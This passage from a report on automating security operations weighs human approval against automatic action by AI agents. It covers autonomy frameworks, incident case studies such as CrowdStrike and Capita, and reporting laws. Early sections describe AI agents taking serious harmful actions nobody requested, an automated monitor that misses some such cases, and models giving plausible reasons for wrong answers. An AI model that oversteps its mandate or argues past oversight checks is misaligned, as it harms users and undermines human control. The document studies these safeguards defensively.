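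Anthropic compared manual approval with automatic mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's earlier article reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It conceded that the check might be worse for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

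*Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026) makes the opposite case. It was published by UnderDefense, which sells a monitoring service in which human analysts approve the more serious actions. It argues that an agent that is right 99% of the time will still make many mistakes if it takes thousands of actions a day. That's true, but a reviewer who catches 14% of those mistakes leaves most of them in place.

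A stronger argument for keeping people involved is that they know the business. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anybody who doesn't know the schedule. People usually know such things, but not always. An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues saw a flood of unusual traffic and asked the networking team, who didn't know what it was either. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

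People who favour human approval also say that somebody must answer for the outcome. A security chief in the study by Thurner and colleagues doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would accept an AI's mistake as an explanation. But an analyst who clicks "yes" to nearly everything can be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. This is another reason to hold whoever sets the software's limits in advance responsible.

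The two sides' slogans exaggerate their disagreement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and UnderDefense lets software make easily reversible changes alone and wants approvals to stay rare. They differ more over actions that are both urgent and disruptive. No experiment has tested how experienced security staff decide on such actions under realistic time pressure when some of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

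### Matching autonomy to the task

Several proposals try to settle the matter task by task. In May 2025, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, set out five levels of autonomy, inspired by the levels used for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; analysts investigate and respond by hand |
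| 1 | Rank alerts and suggest responses |
| 2 | Prepare a response and carry it out once a person approves |
| 3 | Carry out defined responses while people supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Handle whole incidents while people set policy and audit the results |

They calculate the appropriate degree of autonomy, A, from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the trust T that the system has earned, each between 0 and 1:

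A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, its past performance and its certainty. The system gets high autonomy to block an address known to be malicious, but low autonomy to investigate an attack through a previously unknown flaw.

The formula has a serious problem: high trust can give the software too much autonomy over dangerous actions. Suppose shutting down payments scores 0.9 for both complexity and risk, with equal weights of 0.5. At a trust of 0.5, autonomy is 0.55, which is level 2, so the software needs a person's approval. At a trust of 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.91, which is level 4. With complete trust, risk no longer affects the score. Good explanations also raise trust, yet one engineer told Thurner and colleagues that language models can give plausible reasons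 for wrong answers. A bank using the formula should cap autonomy for actions it can't undo, however well the software has performed on other things.

Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in war games on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Attackers targeted depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and a driverless train, while a language-model assistant helped the defenders. The share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, investigations shortened from three hours to one, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The assistant worked mainly at level 2, with more freedom for some routine tasks, and analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks. The results are promising for an assistant that asks before acting, but the exercises didn't compare the five levels with one another, so they can't show that the framework's choice of level is right.

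UnderDefense uses a simpler rule, based on whether the organisation can undo the action. Software may look things up freely. It may make reversible changes, such as adding a firewall rule, if it notifies people at once, but it needs approval for irreversible ones. This rule is easier to apply than a formula, but UnderDefense counts isolating a machine and disabling an account as irreversible, and staff can usually reverse both quickly. Waiting for approval is too cautious for the loan officer's laptop but about right for the administrator's account that starts the card settlement job.

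### What organisations allow

UnderDefense also writes that roughly 70% of organisations let AI recommend actions that a person then approves, and that only about 14% let it fix problems unsupervised. It doesn't identify the survey or its sponsor, or give the number of organisations, and the figures favour the kind of service it sells. They also leave about 16% of organisations unaccounted for. "Unsupervised" could mean anything from deleting a suspicious email to disabling an administrator's account, so readers could learn little from the 14% figure even if the sample were good.

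Two better-documented studies cover what practitioners want. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners said that detection and first analysis need a human in the loop, but they answered in 2022 or earlier, before most centres had language models. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026, and only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. Both samples are too small to show how common these views are.

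Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little wish for anything in between. An approval gate, where software proposes an action and a person approves it, falls in between. Analysts may have good reason to dislike this arrangement, since the software does the interesting work and they are left responsible for the decision. Their preference doesn't show that either extreme is safer, but it does suggest that a bank shouldn't expect analysts to be enthusiastic reviewers just because it has added an approval step.

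### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need a workload small enough to let them consider each decision seriously. The bank could start by counting how many requests each analyst gets per shift. If analysts have approved nearly every request of one kind for months, and a careful audit finds that they were right to, the bank can let the software take those actions without approval and have people audit a sample.

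The reviewer also needs time. In the phishing experiment, analysts spent about two minutes on each email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) An analyst with 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each. Telling analysts to be more thorough makes the queue longer, as may have happened in the financial firms' trial, where approval took three hours.

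The most neglected condition is probably evidence that comes from outside the system under review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested ways for language models to sort alerts, without human participants. When a model reviewed its own conclusion in the same context, it could introduce new errors. In a new design, the model stated its conclusion first, a separate context challenged it, and closing an alert required stronger evidence. This cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's automated check similarly ignores the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved.

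People probably benefit from the same separation. The bank could show an analyst the login records and ask for a judgement before revealing the AI's verdict. For a payment shutdown, the analyst should ring the payments team and check the affected servers, because a second summary from the same software adds little.

Requiring analysts to write down their reasons is less reliable than it sounds. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from their own systems. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. A better test is to occasionally plant wrong requests that have no effect if approved, and count how many the staff refuse. The bank would then know its own catch rate instead of assuming 80%.

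Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse an action the software recommends. Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick approval. Analysts at outside providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on every suspicion for fear of fines or of looking incompetent, and one said they had no authority to shut anything down. If the bank's software recommends taking payments offline at eight on a Friday evening, the analyst on duty needs to know that they may refuse, whom to ring if unsure, and that the bank won't punish a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

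## Case reports: damage done by automated defences and by waiting for people

An analyst who can refuse a bad recommendation will still approve it if nothing on the screen looks wrong. Six well-documented incidents help show when a person could have noticed the problem and when only another safeguard would have helped. In four, involving McAfee, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Italy's Piracy Shield, a defence cut off legitimate systems. In the other two, at Target and Capita, the tools raised the alarm early but people responded too late.

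We can't calculate an error rate from incidents like these, because companies rarely report updates that worked or mistakes they caught in time. McAfee's faulty update was number 5958 in its series, so thousands of others presumably went out without making the news. Small mistakes get a short news story at most, such as TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Late responses are probably even harder to count, because an unread alert is less noticeable than a crashed computer and may never come to light unless somebody investigates a theft.

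### McAfee: an antivirus update that removed part of Windows

McAfee's antivirus software compared the files on a computer with descriptions of known viruses and quarantined any that matched. The company sent out new descriptions regularly, and many organisations' computers installed them automatically.

On 21 April 2010, at 2 p.m. British time, McAfee released a file of virus descriptions that contained an error, according to its statement in Krebs on Security (2010). US-CERT warned in *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) that, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software mistook svchost.exe for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. Windows uses svchost.exe to run background services, including networking. The software treated this harmless file as it was meant to treat a virus.

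Computers that lost the file kept restarting or lost their network connection. By early afternoon on the US east coast, a thread about the problem on McAfee's support forum had more than 27,000 views. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that McAfee's central management tool seemed to have spread the bad update faster within organisations. The tool could not reverse the damage, because the affected computers could no longer connect to it.

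McAfee could have stopped the update by testing it on an ordinary Windows XP computer. A customer could have tried it on a few machines first. The person at the keyboard had much less chance of catching the mistake, because they saw a warning that svchost.exe contained a virus, and few office workers could have known it was false.

McAfee soon released a corrected file. It also told anyone who had seen the virus warning not to restart the computer before repairing it, according to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*. Two days after the faulty update, it published a tool that restored svchost.exe. But BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that computers that had quarantined svchost.exe couldn't go online to download the tool, so somebody had to carry it to them.

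*McAfee Apologizes for Killing Windows* (Courbanou, 2010) reported the company's apology. One customer told McAfee that this had happened before and would happen again. An apology and a corrected file don't stop the next wrong description from removing a different part of Windows. A protected-asset list would prevent this if it stopped the software from removing any file that Windows needs to start or connect. An intruder could exploit such a list by giving malware the name of a protected file, so the software should also check that the file is identical to Microsoft's original.

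### CrowdStrike: a rule that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of the operating system, where it can detect and stop malware early, but where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the program at length and releases them in stages. It also sends out small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, to respond quickly to new attack methods.

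On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules to collect data on possible new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), rules of this type could check 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program had never had to read it. One of the new rules required a specific 21st value, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, which crashed Windows.

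A faulty Falcon update caused the crash, not a false alarm, so more accurate detection would not have prevented it.

Several checks had given CrowdStrike false confidence in the new rule. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this type of rule passed a stress test in March, and four such rules had since worked on customers' computers. The automatic validator also approved the new rule, because it too assumed that the program would supply 21 values. None of these checks caught that mistake, so their agreement was weak evidence that the rule was safe.

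CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used network scans to check 2,232 US hospitals and found disrupted services at 759 (34%). Most of the services were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

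Only CrowdStrike could have stopped the update. Cautious customers could choose to run a version of the program one or two releases behind the latest, but that choice didn't cover detection rules. A hospital that had kept an older version could therefore receive the faulty rule at the same time as everyone else.

Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. To repair the others, staff had to start Windows in its limited "safe mode" and delete the file, separately on each computer unless they could automate the work, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers running Falcon were online again, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

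CrowdStrike then corrected the number of values, made the program check for missing ones, and started testing every field with a specific value. It also began releasing rules in stages, pausing after each stage to look for crashes or a surge in false alarms, and let customers choose when and where to install them. Staging is the most valuable of these changes because it can limit the damage from errors that nobody thought to test for. But the July update would still have crashed 85,000 computers if CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those affected.

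### Cloudflare: an outage from turning off a test tool

Cloudflare's network sits between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors. Its firewall inspects incoming requests and blocks attacks. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To protect customers who used React, Cloudflare raised the amount of each request that the firewall could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

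Cloudflare introduced this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare's engineers used a "killswitch" built to disable a misbehaving firewall rule quickly. It had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule that starts another set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, the program then tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist, and returned an error page to the visitor.

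The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network within a minute. It broke websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Automatic alerts brought in staff at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later.

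Like the CrowdStrike crash, this outage was caused by a faulty update, but the repair took 25 minutes instead of days because the servers could still receive instructions. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the company's own security controls kept staff from some of the tools they needed, which may have slowed the repair. Loosening those controls would also help intruders, so a workable compromise is to give a few people emergency access and have them practise using it.

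Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, when an automatic update to its bot-detection system disrupted traffic for over two hours. It had promised changes that it believes would have helped in December, but it hadn't finished making them. After the second outage, it temporarily stopped all changes to its network and planned to make three improvements by the end of March 2026. Configuration changes would go out in stages and reverse automatically if errors rose. Staff would have better emergency access. When part of a security system failed, the network would normally return to a known good setting or let traffic through unchecked, instead of rejecting it.

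With that last change, a firewall that breaks lets attacks through along with everything else, and an attacker may look for a way to break it. Cloudflare says that it will probably let customers choose, for some services, whether a failure blocks traffic or lets it through. A newspaper would presumably prefer to stay online. The fictional bank might reject money transfers but keep showing its branch opening hours.

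The same pressure to fix flaws quickly returned in 2026. In November, outages hit banks, airlines and other institutions, and US officials blamed a push to fix vulnerabilities (ABC News, 2026, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). That week, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that such outages could become normal (Hale, 2026, *You do increase the risk of something going wrong*). The officials' explanation is plausible, but it shouldn't be assumed for every outage. Microsoft traced a global outage of Microsoft 365 to a months-old Windows defect and failures during recovery (Ticong, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause*).

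### Piracy Shield: correct blocks that hit the wrong sites

Italy's Piracy Shield, in full operation since February 2024, protects sports broadcasters rather than computer networks, but it works much like a threat-sharing centre whose members must obey every warning. It sends internet providers the IP addresses and domains of reported pirate streams, which they must block within 30 minutes. The deadline is short because blocking a stream of a football match is useful only while the match is on.

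Blocking a shared address may stop a pirate stream as intended but also cut off every other site that uses that address. Better detection of pirate streams wouldn't prevent this damage, because the stream was identified correctly.

Within its first month, the platform blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare and reportedly some used by Zenlayer, another company whose addresses serve many customers. TorrentFreak's *ISPs Request Records to Show How Piracy Fight Blocked Legitimate Sites* reports that an association of internet providers asked the Italian regulator who had ordered the Cloudflare block and why. *Collateral Damage in Italy's Piracy Shield*, by Prado, Sommese and colleagues, reports that the platform has also disrupted Google Drive.

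The regulator doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses, but researchers reconstructed it from a leaked copy. In June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. The blocks affected 7,114 other domain names, according to slides the researchers presented at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Only 1,931 of those domains responded when the researchers tried to load them. The researchers sorted 1,127 sites by hand and found that 510 had nothing to do with streaming.

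The 7,114 figure therefore probably overstates the harm to legitimate sites, and the 510 figure probably understates it. Most of the confirmed damage came from blocking 131 addresses, or 1.2% of those on the list, which accounted for 508 cases. Checking those addresses first could have prevented much of the harm without delaying the other 99% of blocks.

The internet providers had half an hour to carry out an order, so they were in a poor position to stop a mistake. Whoever reported or approved an address was much better placed to do so, and could have looked up how many other sites used it, as in the low-regret method. Software can make that check in seconds, and a person could then examine the few addresses that fail it.

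Somebody has to notice a block before it can be undone. The owner of a small website abroad may not know that Italian visitors can't reach it, or whom to ask. One blocked address hosted 19 legitimate Albanian websites, which were still unreachable from Italy when the researchers presented their results. If the purpose was to stop a live broadcast, the block could have expired that night. Over a year after the problems with Cloudflare and Zenlayer, hundreds of legitimate sites were still on blocked addresses, so any changes the regulator had made by then were not enough.

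### Target: two weeks of unanswered warnings

Target, a large American retailer, had bought software from the security company FireEye to detect malware on its network. The software could automatically delete what it found, but Target reportedly didn't allow this and left the decision to its security team.

The main public account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff relied on press reports and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong. According to the report, intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had installed malware that copied card details on most of Target's tills.

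That day, they also installed a second program to move the stolen data out of the network. FireEye's software raised an urgent alert then, and again when the intruders updated the program around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server a few days earlier. Nobody acted on the warnings. The intruders began moving the data out on 2 December, and Target says it first learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted it. The intruders took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

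Target's team had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the start of the theft, so they didn't need to react at machine speed. But the alert gave the malware only a generic name, "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggest that if the system raised many false alarms, the team may have taken this for another one. The intruders had also disguised the program as a legitimate tool for managing computers. An analyst with a long queue might have dismissed the alert in a few seconds instead of investigating further.

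Automatic deletion would probably have delayed the theft but might not have stopped it. The malware on the tills would have kept collecting card numbers, and the intruders, who had already updated their program twice, could have installed another version. Deletion would have been most useful if it had also prompted somebody to investigate how the program got there.

Target removed most of the malware by 15 December and told the public four days later. Replacing its software would not recover the stolen data. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that in March 2014 Target's finance chief told senators the company was asking whether different judgements might have led to a different outcome.

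### Capita: 58 hours to disconnect a laptop

Capita runs services for other organisations in the UK, including pension administration. Its software was supposed to spot malware on employees' computers and alert a security operations centre, where an analyst would decide what to do. The centre aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour.

ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the UK's data-protection regulator, gives an unusually precise timeline of what happened instead:

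| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | The software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A second alert warns that the centre is missing its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with an administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The centre quarantines the device |
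| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out of the network |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder starts deploying ransomware |

The intruder took data about 6.66 million people, including bank details, health information and criminal record checks. Nearly all of Capita's systems were working again by mid-May, but the company couldn't recover the stolen data.

Capita told the ICO that its software had immediately stopped the suspicious program. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers hadn't mentioned this, and that in any case the program had already run long enough to download two hacking tools. The centre couldn't disconnect the device automatically, so the device stayed connected until an analyst got to it.

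The centre usually had one analyst per shift. In every month since November 2022, it had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts. The ICO concluded that the centre would probably have contained the intruder if it had quarantined the device within an hour, or even within four. That seems right, because the device's user had only an ordinary account and the intruder took more than four hours to gain an administrator's account.

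The case for automatic isolation at Capita is therefore very strong, although the company would still have needed to choose the trigger carefully. The ICO removed the daily number of high-priority alerts from the published notice, so outsiders can't work out how many employees would have lost their connection if each of those alerts had isolated a device. The ICO suggests that the software should have raised the alert to the highest priority once it recognised the two hacking tools, which often precede ransomware. Isolating devices only at that level would have interrupted fewer people than isolating them on every high-priority alert.

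Isolation on 24 March did not remove the intruder, who by then had an administrator account. The centre's instructions said to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO couldn't establish whether anyone did. The theft began five days after the isolation.

Capita had approved money to improve the centre two months before the attack. It has since more than doubled its number of analysts and restricted what administrator accounts can reach. In October 2025 it accepted a fine of £14 million. Firms with enough staff can also respond slowly. SANS lists alerts that "fire but never page anyone" among the features of a 2026 attack on an AI company.

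### Which safeguard fits which mistake

The table shows how the main safeguards would probably have affected each case.

| Case | What went wrong | Staged rollout | Protected-asset list | Automatic undo | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Wrong detection | Helps, if the first group includes Windows XP | Prevents it | Helps only if it works offline | Little help |
| CrowdStrike | Faulty update | Limits it to the first group | No help | Helps only if it works after a crash | No help |
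| Cloudflare | Faulty update | Limits it to the first servers | No help | Saves about 20 minutes | No help |
| Piracy Shield | Correct block with side effects | Little help | Prevents the worst cases | Limits how long each block lasts | Helps, if the person checks who else uses the address |
| Target | Warnings ignored | Not relevant | Could cause the same delay | Makes it safer to let software act | Already required, and it failed |
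| Capita | Containment too late | Not relevant | Lets software act on ordinary laptops | Makes it safer to let software act | Already required, and it came too late |

Staged rollout works best when the damage is obvious. A crashed computer stops reporting within minutes, and a server that returns errors sets off an alarm. But if Italy had first tried its blocks with one internet provider, few people would have noticed that 19 Albanian websites were missing. Staging also delays protection for everyone outside the first group. That delay would have done little harm in the CrowdStrike case, because the new rules only collected data. Even Cloudflare, whose business depends on reacting quickly, concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds.

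A protected-asset list is the best safeguard against a wrong detection, because it limits the action whatever the reason for the error. It can't stop a faulty update from crashing the security software. It can also reproduce the failure at Target, where the intruders' program was on a server inside the company's network. If Target had put that server on a protected list, as a cautious company might well do, the software would have waited for the same people who missed the alerts. The bank could avoid this by letting the software quarantine a suspicious file on a protected server but not disconnect the server, and by having the system phone someone when a request goes unanswered.

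Whether a mistake can be undone automatically depends on what it has broken. Cloudflare could reverse its change across the network in about a minute because its servers were still able to receive updates. McAfee and CrowdStrike had corrected files ready long before most customers could use them, because the damaged computers couldn't connect or start. Security software therefore needs a way to recover without the network. For example, a computer that crashes twice after an update could start the third time without that update. Cloudflare's killswitch set off its outage, so companies also need to test their emergency controls as carefully as everything else.

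### When a person would have approved the mistake

Human approval would not have helped in the CrowdStrike case. People were already involved, because the company's engineers wrote the faulty rule. An approver would have seen a rule that had passed its automatic check and belonged to a type that had worked four times before. To find the mistake, they would have had to compare the rule with the program's code and notice that the code supplied 20 values when the rule needed 21. A customer asked to approve the update would have had even less information.

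People at Cloudflare decided to turn off the test tool, and they followed the standard procedure. They were right that the tool had no effect on customers, but their reasoning was incomplete. A second engineer would almost certainly have agreed with the decision.

Whether requiring human approval would have helped in the McAfee case depends on who would have been asked. A manager approving the release would have seen a routine file of virus descriptions. An employee would have seen a virus warning and probably clicked "yes". But an administrator who got the same request from 500 computers at once, all about a basic part of Windows, would have had good reason to suspect a false alarm. A limit on the number of machines affected would have alerted the administrator to that pattern after the first few.

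Human approval would have helped most with Piracy Shield, because there was evidence of the problem before the block. Anyone who looked up the address would have seen that it belonged to Cloudflare. But the approver would also have needed the authority to refuse the block and a reason to care about websites unrelated to the broadcaster.

In the two faulty updates, a person could have decided how fast the change should spread. Even without knowing about the hidden bug, Cloudflare's engineers could have asked why a change that turned off a test tool had to reach every server within seconds. A company can decide the speed for each type of update in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. Before the bank installs its suppliers' software, it should ask them which updates it can hold back and how it would repair a thousand computers that won't start.

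## Laws, official guidance and national programmes

The fictional bank can agree with its suppliers which updates it may hold back, but the law determines how soon it must tell a regulator about the stolen files and whether it may delete them from the dental practice's server. The main laws leave organisations largely free to automate what they do on their own networks. They are stricter when other people need to know about an attack, and strictest when the defender wants to access a machine it doesn't own.

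### What the US sharing act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own systems for attacks, take defensive measures on them, and share threat indicators with one another and the government. With written consent, a company can also monitor and defend someone else's systems, as security firms do for their clients.

Under the act, a defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat. Blocking an address, isolating a laptop and disabling an account all qualify, whether an analyst or a playbook triggers them. The definition excludes measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm other people's systems or data, or give unauthorised access to them, unless the owner has consented. The bank may therefore block all traffic from the dental practice's server, but the act doesn't let it log in and delete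 the files.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share information under the act are protected from lawsuits, from antitrust claims when competitors exchange warnings, and from federal and state laws that could make the information public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that regulators can't use the information against the company that supplied it, and that protection from lawsuits is stronger for information sent through channels designated by the Department of Homeland Security. A playbook that reports to the government should use one of those channels, because information emailed directly to an official might not get the same protection.

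The act gives less legal protection to automated response than to automated sharing. The Congressional Research Service lists protective actions among the activities the act shields from liability, but the liability section itself names only monitoring and sharing. If the bank's software wrongly blocked a payroll service, the service's lawyers would probably argue that the act doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

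Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Either a person or software can do this, so the act doesn't require a human check. Privacy was one of the main objections to the bill in 2015, but inspectors general have since found no personal information shared in violation of the act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2018 that all seven agencies involved had issued final privacy guidelines. This record mostly concerns short technical indicators, which are easy to clean. An AI agent's notice about the call to the loan officer would contain sentences about people, and a filter that looks for account numbers might miss "the officer's manager was off sick".

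Sharing remains voluntary. The act doesn't oblige anybody to send a warning or to act on one.

### An act that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the act for ten years. It has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The extension that ended the second lapse ran to the end of September, and a stopgap funding law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

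Companies can still share during a lapse, but the protections don't cover what they share. Automated feeds keep sending unless somebody stops them, so the bank's lawyers should decide beforehand whether the feed continues. The playbook's "valid until" date is a convenient place to record when they need to review that decision.

Most of the dispute over renewal concerns how long it should last and whether it should include limits on federal pressure over online speech. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups are pressing Congress for a long extension, and that the House has put one lasting until 2035 into its annual defence bill. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have proposed renewing the act unchanged for ten years. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's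 homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal also bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

The act deals with technical traces of attacks rather than with what people post, so Congress could pass the renewal and the ban separately. Paul has more leverage if they are tied together, because many senators want the renewal.

It is hard to tell how much harm the lapses have done. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, has not noticed much change in sharing, according to Bureaucracy Times. The industry groups say that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. Daniel's observation is better evidence than a lobbying letter, but both lapses were short and everyone expected Congress to end them, so they show little about what a permanent lapse would do. Legal protection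 is also not enough to keep organisations sharing, since participation in the government's automated feed fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, when the act was fully in force.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, lists long-term liability protection as one of 16 policy options. Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, and that the age of the 2015 act makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act's definitions don't explicitly cover industrial control equipment or devices such as home routers. A renewal could fix those gaps, but another short-term extension would leave the 2015 wording in place.

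### Reports with a deadline

Other laws require organisations to report attacks. The table shows three of the most important.

| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and hosting | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | A fuller report at 72 hours; a final one a month after that | Applies through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
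| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe incident | A fuller report at 72 hours; a final one 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller report for an incident | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| US CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has happened; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when important facts change | Not yet binding |

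The reporting deadlines in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) take effect only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that had not finished writing the NIS2 directive into national law.

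A bank would mostly follow different rules. EU banks report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banking regulators allow 36 hours after a bank determines that a serious incident has occurred. The dental practice's server hosting company could come under NIS2, and the maker of the file server's software under the Cyber Resilience Act, so three companies could have to report the events of one Friday night on three timetables. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, which would greatly reduce duplicate data entry.

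Reporting deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, and automation makes that moment harder to identify. An ordinary alert shouldn't count as awareness, because most alerts are false. Suppose, though, that a bank's software judges an attack 95% likely, isolates six laptops at 19:00 on Friday and sends a message that nobody reads until Monday. A regulator might well ask why the bank considered itself unaware all weekend. Any automatic containment above a chosen size should therefore trigger a phone call to somebody who can decide whether the incident is reportable.

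### What software can fill in

A machine is better than a tired analyst at copying times, affected systems, internet addresses and the number of customers who couldn't log in into the form. It can also calculate the deadlines and warn the duty manager two hours before each one. A person can then check the form and release it, as in the Slovenian electricity demonstration.

Other parts of NIS2 reporting need judgement. In the first report, the organisation should state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others, so somebody has to judge what could happen next. The final report gives the probable cause. Software that detects a login from abroad may suggest a stolen password, but a loan officer's account of a telephone call may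 be needed to explain how the intruder got it.

Sending the early warning automatically seems reasonable in a clear-cut case, such as ransomware running on ten servers, if nobody has answered the phone and the deadline is near. The warning contains little, and the organisation can correct it later. But a system that reported every suspicious login as a precaution would overwhelm the regulator, as bulk flaw reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers.

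The Cyber Resilience Act avoids some of that problem by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer whose AI agents find 4,000 possible flaws in its own product doesn't have to report them all within a day. The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw, so a customer's log entry matters more than a model's severity rating.

The same act also affects who decides when to install a fix. From December 2027, products will generally have to install security updates automatically by default where appropriate, and give users an easy way to opt out or postpone them. The act's preamble makes an exception for products in professional networks, especially industrial ones, where an automatic update could interfere with operations. That exception looks wise after the CrowdStrike outage, but it leaves many of the organisations that are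 slowest to install fixes to do so themselves.

US federal agencies have less choice, because in June 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Three days is long enough for a staged rollout if an agency starts on the first morning, but it leaves little time to repair a bad first attempt.

### What official guidance reserves for people

No general rule in these laws requires a person to approve isolating a system or locking an account. Guidance from security agencies comes closer to requiring this, but organisations are mostly free to ignore it.

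In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts published joint guidance on AI agents of all kinds. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Three of its recommendations bear directly on automated response:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. The agent doesn't.
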